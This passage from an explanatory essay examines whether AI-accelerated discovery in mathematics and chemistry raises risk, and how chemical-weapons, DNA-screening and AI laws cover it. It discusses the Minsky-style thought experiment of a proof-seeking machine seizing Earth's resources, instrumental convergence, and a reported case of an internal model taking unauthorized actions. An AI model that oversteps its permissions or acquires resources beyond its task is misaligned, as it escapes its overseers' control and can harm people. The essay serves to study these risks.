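
Critics object that this problem grows with the task. A proof holds only for its specification and its assumptions about the world, and no one has a reliable mathematical model of how people will react to a chatbot's advice or of everything a new molecule might do in the body. There is also no precise definition of harm that covers all the cases people care about. Even in computing, a proof can depend on a false assumption about the hardware. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that could let one program infer another's secrets. A proof that assumed an ideal processor would not have ruled them out.

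Proponents reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then has to cover all of them. In the robot example, the designers could assume that people approach at up to 3 metres per second and set the distance that triggers a stop to more than 0.8 metres. A separate monitor could shut the robot down if its sensor failed or someone moved faster than the model allowed. Proponents point out that testing also depends on assumptions about the world but often leaves them unstated, and that writing them down lets other people criticize them.

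This is a good reply for robots, encryption software and other systems with a limited set of actions, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. A cautious world model may rule out nearly everything useful the assistant could do, and a narrow specification, such as never revealing a password, leaves most harms uncovered. AI could help build better world models, but people would then have to check those models against reality, which no proof assistant can do.

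### A harmless problem and a harmful way to solve it

The specification matters even when the task seems harmless. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment, which it attributes "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, about a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The machine takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers, because they would improve its chances of finding a proof. It has no hostility towards people, but its goal gives it no reason to leave any resources for them.

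The danger exists even if extra computers help only slightly. Suppose the machine has a 99 percent chance of finding a proof with the computers it has, and a 99.1 percent chance if it takes over everything. If only the proof counts, it will choose the second option. The same is true of many other goals, because more computing power helps with most of them. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

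In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that designers could avoid this catastrophe. If a system tried to prove the hypothesis only because someone had asked it to, destroying that person would defeat its purpose. Even a crude check on how much matter an action would affect could prompt the system to examine the consequences more carefully. He also expected many smaller mistakes in the laboratory to give developers warning. He thought the real danger was making the proof the system's only ultimate goal, because the system would then lose the context that made the request reasonable.

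Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis without anything of the kind happening. But a person guided Claude, so this was hardly a test of a machine with a single goal. The reward in a training step somewhat resembles the design Yudkowsky warned against, since it often counts only whether the answer is right. A model trained this way need not adopt that reward as its only goal, but it may learn to give too little weight to what the reward leaves out.

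In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the long-running internal model behind the unit-distance disproof had taken unauthorized actions while employees were using it. The company paused access and added safeguards in response. These actions were far less serious than anything in Minsky's story, and an agent working for days on a business task could have behaved the same way. The risk therefore comes from long-running AI agents in general, and choosing a harmless subject such as geometry does not remove it.

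## Whether faster discovery raises or lowers risk

An AI system could add to danger without misbehaving, simply by making discoveries arrive faster than people can prepare for them. The argument runs as follows:

- Some discoveries are dangerous.
- AI makes discoveries arrive sooner, including the dangerous ones.
- Governments, companies and professions adapt more slowly than discoveries arrive.
- People are therefore more exposed to dangers they have no protection against.

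Critics dispute each step, arguing that neither mathematics nor chemistry is likely to produce a catastrophe, that AI has led to more papers but not more progress, that institutions can use AI too, and that faster research also produces defences sooner.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would, by default, destroy the civilization that drew it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck. For example, an atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, any capable student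 could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have prevented this by confiscating all the glass.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has become much better at stopping individuals from committing terrible crimes and at getting states to cooperate. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

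No discovery has devastated civilization so far, but that is weak evidence that no such discovery exists. If one major discovery in 10,000 would do so, there would still be a 90 percent chance of making 1,000 major discoveries without encountering one.

A better objection is that neither mathematics nor chemistry offers an obvious candidate for a black ball. A broken cipher could do enormous financial damage, but it would not kill 15 percent of humanity by itself. Someone who designs a new poison still has to manufacture it in quantity. Most theorems in pure mathematics can't hurt anyone, so ten times as many theorems need not mean anywhere near ten times the danger. This is a strong reply to fears of a black ball, but the argument about speed holds even if there are only grey balls, and both fields have produced those.

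### Institutions that keep their old schedule

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

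If discovery became ten times faster and people also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, the same events would simply happen sooner. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case in which technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Some researchers think a century of progress within a decade is likely if AI keeps improving. They estimate that this would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, or less than 1.5-fold in a decade, so nearly all of the growth would have to come from AI.

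Institutions can adapt, though. Regulators can use the same models as researchers, and they sometimes act before a danger arrives. NIST began choosing post-quantum algorithms before anyone had a quantum computer that could break RSA. Lean's developers fixed a serious bug an hour after someone reported it. But the US timeline for replacing vulnerable algorithms runs to 2035, even though several replacements already exist. Much of that time is spent finding, testing and replacing equipment, and better advice shortens this work only somewhat. The premise is therefore stronger where protection means changing many devices or habits than where one team can issue a patch.

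MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that such a decade would pose distinctive challenges because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but not that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

### Shorter dangers, but more of them at once

Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers an easy way to do great harm, and closing when protection becomes affordable or the method stops being feasible. If faster science brings the protection sooner, each dangerous period gets shorter.

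Whether total exposure falls depends on which steps speed up. Suppose researchers discover a new danger every ten years, find a defence two years after each discovery, and need another eight years to install it everywhere. Each danger then lasts ten years, so on average there is one unresolved danger at any time.

Now suppose research of every kind becomes five times as fast but installation still takes eight years. A new danger appears every two years, and researchers find a defence 0.4 years later. Each danger lasts 8.4 years, a little less than before, but 8.4 / 2 = 4.2 dangers are open at once. If installation also became five times as fast, each danger would last two years and only one would be open at a time, as before.

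When installation is slow, faster discovery therefore raises the risk in any given year but reduces the exposure from each discovery. People who expect a fixed list of dangerous discoveries may prefer to get through it quickly, since each danger then brings 8.4 years of exposure instead of ten. People who care about the next decade have reason to prefer a slower pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years. Several dangers open at once may also add more risk than the same dangers would separately, because the same few experts have to deal with all of them.

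Faster discovery can also reduce harm from dangers that already exist. For example, finding a substitute for a toxic factory solvent a year sooner prevents a year of harm. But other dangers may never have a good defence, and for those, faster discovery only makes the exposure start earlier.

It is best to find a weakness before anyone relies on the flawed system, as happened with HAWK. Finding flaws faster in proposed ciphers is therefore almost purely protective, but finding them faster in ciphers already in use can either protect people or expose them.

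### Choosing what to speed up

Differential technological development, which Bostrom first proposed in 2002, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the order can matter. If a vaccine exists before somebody can make the disease, there may never be a period when people are exposed to that threat without a vaccine. One of Bostrom's examples is uranium enrichment by laser, which he thinks researchers should not pursue because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bombs.

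The principle requires some idea of what a discovery will do. Bostrom admits that it makes no sense in his original picture of the urn, where the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along.

In pure mathematics, it is often hard to tell in advance which discoveries will prove dangerous. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory. Less than forty years later, number theory became the basis of RSA, a cipher that armies, banks and criminals could all use. A committee that wanted to slow dangerous mathematics in 1940 would have had no reason to pick out number theory, and a ban would have done far more harm than good.

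Cryptographers already know which problems current ciphers depend on, including factoring and certain lattice problems, so a company can recognize that a much faster method for one of these would be dangerous. It can have its agents look for weaknesses in proposed ciphers before deployed ones, prepare for disclosure before the search begins, and use computing time to prove that important software is correct. These measures steer only the small part of mathematics whose uses people already understand.

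A model that gets better at geometry may also get better at attacking ciphers, so avoiding dangerous topics does not guarantee that its abilities stay harmless. The few companies with the strongest models also have the most control over what gets attention, and outsiders have little influence. NPR reported that even the mathematics advisory group OpenAI helped set up has no say over the pace of the company's internal work.

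Chemists usually know much more than pure mathematicians about the intended use of their work. Someone looking for an antidote, a battery material or a less toxic solvent chooses the goal before choosing the molecules. A government can fund detectors and antidotes, and suppliers can restrict the ingredients of known weapons. But the intended use doesn't always reveal the risks. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safer refrigerants, and researchers didn't warn that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Models that predict toxicity can also help people develop poisons as well as medicines. Steering chemistry toward safer uses is still a realistic policy despite these failures, but governments would be guessing if they tried to do the same for most of pure mathematics.

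### More papers without more progress

Scientists can publish more papers without making faster progress, so the results of 2026 may not show that AI speeds up discovery overall. The yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that progress, by any available measure, stayed constant or even slowed. They call this mismatch the production-progress paradox.

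Narayanan and Kapoor draw some of their evidence from Nobel Prizes. In 1970, about 90 percent of the prizewinning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 the share was 50 percent. Either major discoveries have become rarer or people take longer to recognize them. Another measure counts disruptive papers, defined as those that later papers cite without also citing the work they built on. The number of such papers has stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers has grown sharply. But changing citation habits could explain part of that, and the measure does not count AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. They acknowledge these weaknesses and rely on the fact that several flawed measures show the same trend.

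They suggest that publishing too many papers may itself slow progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows they rely on well-known work and overlook unusual ideas. If so, using AI to write more papers would not speed up progress, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

Even good results can slow a field. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others advised students to avoid the subject. Thurston thought the subject still had more to offer, but his papers were hard to follow and he had already proved the most prestigious theorems, so newcomers had little reason to learn it.

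A commenter on the essay objected that it describes AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it criticizes are about very different future systems. That objection has gained more force in mathematics, where models have since settled problems that people had worked on for decades, than in experimental science.

The paradox is also less reassuring about danger than about progress. An attacker can use a working method for breaking a cipher without understanding why it works, and before it has reached any textbook. Designing a replacement that people can trust usually requires more understanding. Producing many results that nobody understands could therefore help attackers more than defenders.

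### What the large studies measured

Two large studies measured what happens to scientists who take up AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines AI as a research method, while *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines it as a writing aid.

| | Hao and colleagues | Kusumegi and colleagues |
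|---|---|---|
| Papers | 41.3 million from 1980 to 2025, in six natural sciences including chemistry but not mathematics | 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024, in many fields including mathematics |
| Sign of AI use | A trained classifier recognizes AI methods from the title and abstract | Word patterns in the abstract resemble AI-written text |
| Output of users | 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists | 36.2 to 59.8 percent more papers, depending on the preprint site |
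| Breadth | AI papers cover 4.63 percent less ground than other papers | Users cite more books and more recent, less-cited papers |

To measure breadth, Hao's team converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They compared the spread of equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The 4.63 percent difference means that AI work clusters more tightly, mostly in areas with plenty of data. It does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, because only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI. Papers that followed up on the AI work also engaged with one another 22 percent less.

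The two findings on breadth are compatible, because a chemist can read more widely and still study the same popular materials as others. Hao's team found the same output advantage among scientists with similar early careers, which partly addresses the concern that more productive scientists adopt AI first. Kusumegi's team compared authors before and after their first AI-assisted paper with similar authors who had none. They say this comparison does not establish causation.

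More output also came with weaker signs of quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted papers, so Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished writing often hides weak work. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports substantially higher retraction rates for research that uses AI as a method. Among the kinds of AI use it compared, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* found the highest impact where researchers adapted AI to their own research problem.

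Most of this evidence concerns older systems, and the effect may change direction as models improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes capable enough. As late as November, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found, based on changes in scientific writing, that the effect on research as a whole was still limited.

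### The surge in mathematics

Mathematicians used to be slow to adopt these tools. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had altered up to 22 percent of the text in computer science papers, but no more than 9 percent in mathematics papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv in all fields had grown by about 9 percent a year for three decades. In 2026 the number of mathematics papers on arXiv doubled within a year.

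Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that the increase in papers was largest in mathematics and smaller in more experimental fields. About two-thirds of the extra mathematics papers came from more authors publishing rather than from a few prolific ones, and single-author papers rose by 70 percent. The pattern does not match surveys of which fields use AI most. One explanation is that an agent can help one person finish a theoretical paper but can't replace the team that runs a particle detector. Contaldi's paper is itself an example of the trend, since an AI agent collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction.

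*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares mathematics with the rest of the site and finds only small gaps until the end of 2025, then a clear break. The timing fits AI as a cause, but disclosed AI use accounts for only part of the growth. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined all 32,944 mathematics submissions between 1 March and 20 August. The share whose authors disclosed that AI made a substantive mathematical contribution rose from 1.39 percent in March to 14.09 percent in August. If submissions have doubled, about half of them are additional, far more than 14 percent. Many authors may not disclose their use of AI, or may use it only to write faster, and some of the growth may have other causes.

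Specialists have accepted answers to old, well-known questions. This is better evidence that mathematics has sped up than any of these counts, which don't measure discovery.

### Queues and bottlenecks

When research speeds up unevenly, work piles up at the slowest stage. Suppose a field produces ten results a month that need checking, and its experts can check six. Four are left over each month, so 48 are waiting after a year. A result that joins the end of the queue then waits eight months. If the experts then doubled their capacity to 12 a month, they would need another two years to clear the queue, because it would shrink by only two results a month.

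Anthropic expects academic cryptography to have a queue of unchecked results soon. Its AES attack took a week to find and nearly a month to check. Such a queue is worse for defenders than for attackers, because a bank needs to be confident that an attack is real before it replaces a cipher, while a criminal can simply try it. Experts can reduce the danger by checking a claimed weakness in a widely used cipher before, say, a new result on packing spheres. If proofs are written formally, mathematicians can also check more of them by buying computing time, provided that somebody reads the statements being proved.

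In chemistry, the slow stage is usually physical. Suppose one cycle of designing, making and testing a compound takes ten days, three of them for design. If AI makes design instantaneous, the cycle still takes seven days, so it speeds up by a factor of only

10 / (10 − 3) = 10 / 7 ≈ 1.43

No improvement in design alone can beat this figure. To double the speed, the laboratory would also have to cut the other seven days to five. In a real example, AlphaFold greatly sped up design in structural biology but left slow experiments and clinical trials in place, as seongokryu points out in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. Similar delays are one reason to doubt a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman disputes this forecast in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

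MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant thinking would also make each experiment more useful. If better designs cut a project from ten cycles to five, it would take 35 days instead of 100. Researchers could also reuse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. Overall progress could be rapid even if medicine did not advance, because mathematics and computer science need few experiments. These are fair points, but chemists can't know how many cycles a model will save on an unfamiliar reaction until they have run the experiments.

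### Which premises depend on the field

Mathematics and chemistry differ greatly in where the danger from discoveries comes from and how well people can predict it. In mathematics, the known danger comes mainly from progress on the few problems that ciphers rely on, and elsewhere hardly anyone can predict which theorems will matter. In chemistry, the danger comes from the properties of particular substances, which people can often predict or measure.

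Support for the claim about speed also varies by field. It is strong in pure mathematics, where a model can take an idea to a checked proof without physical work, but much weaker in chemistry, where instruments, materials and purification still limit how fast research can go.

Institutions are slow to respond to discoveries in any field, and how long people stay exposed depends on how many devices, contracts and habits have to change. It matters little whether the discovery came from mathematics or chemistry. The argument that faster discovery raises risk is therefore strongest for cryptography, where a model may find an attack in days but replacing a cipher takes years. The argument is weak for the rest of pure mathematics, because faster proofs there put few people at risk in this way. Chemistry lies in between, because its discoveries come more slowly and are easier to direct towards protection.

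## What existing rules cover and where they stop

Governments wrote most of the rules on dangerous discoveries before AI systems could make such discoveries. The rules on toxic chemicals are among the strictest and include an international treaty. No comparable treaty protects ciphers, and newer AI rules fill only some of the gaps.

### How the chemical weapons ban reaches unnamed molecules

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. C&EN's *The OPCW’s never-ending fight to eliminate chemical weapons* lists Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as the four countries outside it. Members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must criminalize the same acts by people under their jurisdiction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

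The treaty lists the chemicals it controls most closely in three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Members must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. For plants that produce Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. OPCW inspectors then visit plants and compare what they find with the declarations. Any member can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 28 years.

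The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, applies to chemicals outside the convention's schedules because a list can include only chemicals that are already known. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules. A water company can legally store tonnes of it, but an army that fills shells with it has made a chemical weapon.

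The criterion has already applied to unlisted molecules. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, no schedule listed the Novichoks. The attack still violated the treaty, and members agreed to add these agents to Schedule 1 the following year. Similarly, a new molecule that an AI model proposes is a chemical weapon if somebody makes it to poison people, even if no schedule lists it yet.

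The ban is hard to enforce. Routine inspections concentrate on declared plants, and inspectors have no reason to visit a small laboratory that makes a new molecule. They also can't tell from a chemical sample what its owner intended. Declarations can be very incomplete, even when the agents are well known. Syria declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons activities.

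It is also unclear when a design violates the treaty, which bans "developing" chemical weapons but defines them as chemicals and equipment. A molecular structure on a screen is neither. A court would probably consider what the designer intended to do next. Urbina's team searched for toxic molecules as a warning, so its purpose was not prohibited.

### The OPCW's work on AI

In 2025 the OPCW ran a working group on AI. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations, ten of which are mainly about using AI in the organization's own work and helping member states do the same. For instance, the group wants software to flag inconsistencies in member states' declarations, and models to help identify chemicals from measurements.

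The other six recommendations concern monitoring the technology and influencing the people who build it. Some companies offer synthesis-planning software with little or no check on who uses it. The working group wants OPCW staff to keep a list of such companies and warn them about misuse. It suggests that the companies verify users' identities, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

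The OPCW cannot force suppliers to do any of this. The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to certification standards. It does have contacts in the industry. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group, mentions an OPCW meeting in April 2024 with IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture. But suppliers can refuse to cooperate, and a user can run open-source planning software at home without dealing with a company.

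The working group also recommends listing warning signs, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms, sensitive requests made anonymously, and work on toxic chemicals with no legitimate context. Most of these have innocent explanations. A toxicologist looking for an antidote could trigger several of them, so someone still has to find out who the user is and what the work is for.

A more ambitious proposal is to use AI to search for gaps in the schedules. The OPCW group says thousands of unlisted relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal, and suggests predicting how toxic and stable they are, how inspectors could detect them, and how they might be made. This could help inspectors prepare. But the results would also be a catalogue of possible poisons, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely, and a leak could do more harm than the original gap.

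A lack of money may limit this work before the law does. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said the organization was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million and would pause operational activities in December. According to the weapons expert Greg Koblentz, quoted in Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution by October. The unpaid €13.6 million is about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW may have to interrupt its work in Syria, and the shortfall will make it hard to recruit data scientists.

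### Ingredients, custom orders and remote laboratories

Someone with a design for a chemical weapon still needs the ingredients, and governments restrict many of these through overlapping lists. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate export controls, lists both weapons ingredients and equipment that could help make weapons. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* describes a database that combines eight lists, including the Australia Group's and the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

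The database stores chemical structures because one substance can have many names. Aspirin is also called acetylsalicylic acid and 2-acetoxybenzoic acid, so a customs officer comparing names could miss a match. Some entries cover whole families of related molecules, so software that compares structures can catch even a compound that nobody has made before, but only if it belongs to a family on one of the lists.

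Sellers can also screen for suspicious customers. Sandia National Laboratories' *KYC Tool* (2023) helps small and medium-sized chemical companies identify and verify buyers. Guidance from AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, describes warning signs such as a contract that omits a plant's final location. These aids mainly help sellers who are already careful, and the law usually lets companies decide for themselves whether to sell items that are not on the lists.

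AI agents make it less clear who is supposed to know the rules. *Nemo censetur ignorare legem* (Bianchi, Campalani and colleagues, 2025) explains EU law to research chemists. Its title means that nobody is presumed ignorant of the law, a principle that assumes a person decides what to order. If an agent chooses the reagents and a purchasing system sends the order, the laboratory is probably still responsible, but its staff may not realize there is something to check.

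Custom-synthesis companies, which make molecules to order, must follow the rules on listed chemicals, but they seem to have no general duty to screen every order for unlisted poisons. A similar problem arises with what the OPCW group calls a cloud laboratory, where the provider's machines carry out instructions that a customer sends over the internet. The provider buys the materials, so a chemical supplier sees an order from an established laboratory and gets no information about the customer.

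This arrangement could also make misuse easier to catch, because the provider receives every instruction and can keep a record, whereas a glassware seller never learns how the buyer uses it. A RAND study cited by the OPCW group found 15 organizations running cloud laboratories, few enough for officials to contact individually. The group recommends checking users and looking for suspicious requests. When people build their own laboratories, there is no provider to make these checks.

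Ordinary workplace law is the main protection against accidents. In the United States, employers must have a written plan for handling hazardous chemicals in laboratories, and the plan must specify which operations need prior approval. The employer's duty still applies when a model wrote the procedure. But if an agent switches to a more dangerous solvent overnight, it will do so without approval unless someone has programmed it to stop and wait. This gap is fairly narrow, and an employer or regulator could close it with one sentence about automated changes.

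### Why chemistry cannot simply copy the DNA rules

Biologists can order custom DNA much as chemists order custom molecules, and the US government now regulates many DNA orders more strictly. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about these orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began screening orders voluntarily in the following years. In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). It replaced that framework with a stricter one on 5 November 2026.

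NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has tested. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

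The policy's main weakness is that it is tied to federal funding, so it leaves out privately funded laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it does not cover machines already in use and that people can alter DNA without ordering it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NIST has also received no guaranteed funding for the work. About a third of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks US rules could still spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

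Screening suits DNA because an order is a sequence of four letters that software can compare with the genes of known pathogens. Longer matches are less likely to occur by chance. There are about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences of ten letters, so a given one would appear about 3,000 times in a random sequence as long as the human genome. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so an exact match of that length is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

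A small molecule has no such signature. Software can check whether it is on a list, but it has to predict the toxicity of unlisted molecules, and many medicines are toxic at some dose. Suppose 10 of a million orders are malicious, and the software catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders to find the nine. These numbers are invented, but when misuse is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases, as they can in searches for rare makeable compounds.

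Chemists also have more ways around any one supplier. They routinely combine common ingredients from different companies, and a supplier may learn little about the final product from a single purchase. The DNA rules cover genes for some dangerous toxins, such as the protein ricin, which is also on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they do not cover small molecules made by chemical synthesis.

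Chemistry could still borrow parts of the policy. Custom-synthesis firms and remote laboratories could verify customers, keep records and let an independent body test their screening. The requirement for DNA printers would suit laboratory robots particularly well. A robot could reject any plan that a separate, tested program had not cleared. Public funders could make this a condition of their grants without a new law, though private laboratories would again fall outside it.

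### What AI developers and AI laws cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can show they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

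The table covers the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's, and the version of Anthropic's that introduced its CB levels.

| Rules | Chemical misuse | Cryptanalysis | Automated research | Internal use of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with biology | Only as part of cybersecurity | AI research | Yes, for agents that are a substantial advance |
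| Anthropic | Yes, with biology | No formal threshold | AI research and a few other sensitive fields | Yes, in its risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with biological, nuclear and radiological weapons | Only as part of cyberattacks | AI research | Large deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| EU code | Yes | Only as part of cyberattacks | AI research, as one of many capabilities to consider | Doubtful if the developer never offers the model in the EU |
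| California and New York | Yes, for catastrophic harm | Only for largely unsupervised cyberattacks | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

None of them tracks mathematical ability as a danger in itself. Developers publish scores on mathematical tests to show how capable a model is, but no score triggers a safeguard. That is mostly reasonable, since a model can excel at geometry without being useful to a criminal. It would make more sense to track cryptanalysis, the part of mathematics that can cause harm directly. CryptanalysisBench already measures it, and a developer could, for example, require extra security once a model uses a design flaw to break a full-strength cryptographic scheme.

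All of them cover chemical weapons, though some of their wording is specific to biology. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the highest level for biological and chemical risk if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The second test does not mention chemical threats, although robots already handle much of the work in some chemistry laboratories. A chemical weapon made this way might still count under the first test, but only if it were new.

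These rules cover automated research mainly because AI could speed up its own development. A system does not cross a threshold just by producing hundreds of theorems or new reactions. Anthropic's rules come closest to an exception, with a level for models that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons.

California's definition of a catastrophic risk can leave out the discovery of a way to break a cipher. The law concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: help someone create or release a chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escape its developer's control. If a model found a fast attack on RSA while an employee supervised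 it, banks could lose far more than $1 billion, but the discovery itself would fit none of the three. The definition could cover an autonomous agent that later used the attack to steal money.

The state laws also miss small models, because they apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A chemist who trained a molecule-design model on a single AI chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a week, would use about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/165,000 of the limit. Someone could still use the model to search for poisons, as happened with Urbina's. The EU also exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, an exemption that probably covers many university laboratories' own tools.

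California's law adds most by covering developers' internal use of models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use and send the state's emergency office a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months. These requirements could reveal a dangerous model before customers have it. However, the public doesn't see the summaries, and the law doesn't require developers to report ordinary mathematical projects such as OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

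Older rules cover some uses of cryptanalysis. Many governments restrict exports of code-breaking systems under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use technology. The controls generally exempt published information and basic scientific research, so they may hinder a secret sale but not the open publication of a method. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, but it doesn't place that duty on others who discover, say, that a phone's cipher is weak.

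| Route to harm | Rule that applies | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a new toxic molecule as a weapon | General purpose criterion, national criminal law, developers' safeguards | Routine inspections are unlikely to find it, and small design models escape the main AI rules |
| Someone orders ingredients or a custom synthesis | Export controls, supplier checks | Little duty to screen unlisted molecules |
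| Someone uses a remote laboratory | Controls on listed chemicals, the provider's own checks | No general standard for verifying users or screening plans |
| An AI-planned experiment injures someone | Workplace safety law | Approval rules may not cover changes that an agent makes on its own |
| A model breaks a cipher in use | Cyber parts of AI frameworks, controls on code-breaking tools, product security law | No clear duty to warn, and no agreed recipient or timetable |
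| Mathematical discoveries speed up AI development | Developers' frameworks, EU code | The state laws do not treat this as a risk in itself |
| A developer uses a dangerous model internally | Developers' frameworks, state laws | Limited to large developers and mostly to catastrophic risks |

### Governing models or governing fields

Some people think these gaps call for better rules on AI models in general, and others want institutions within each field to fill them.

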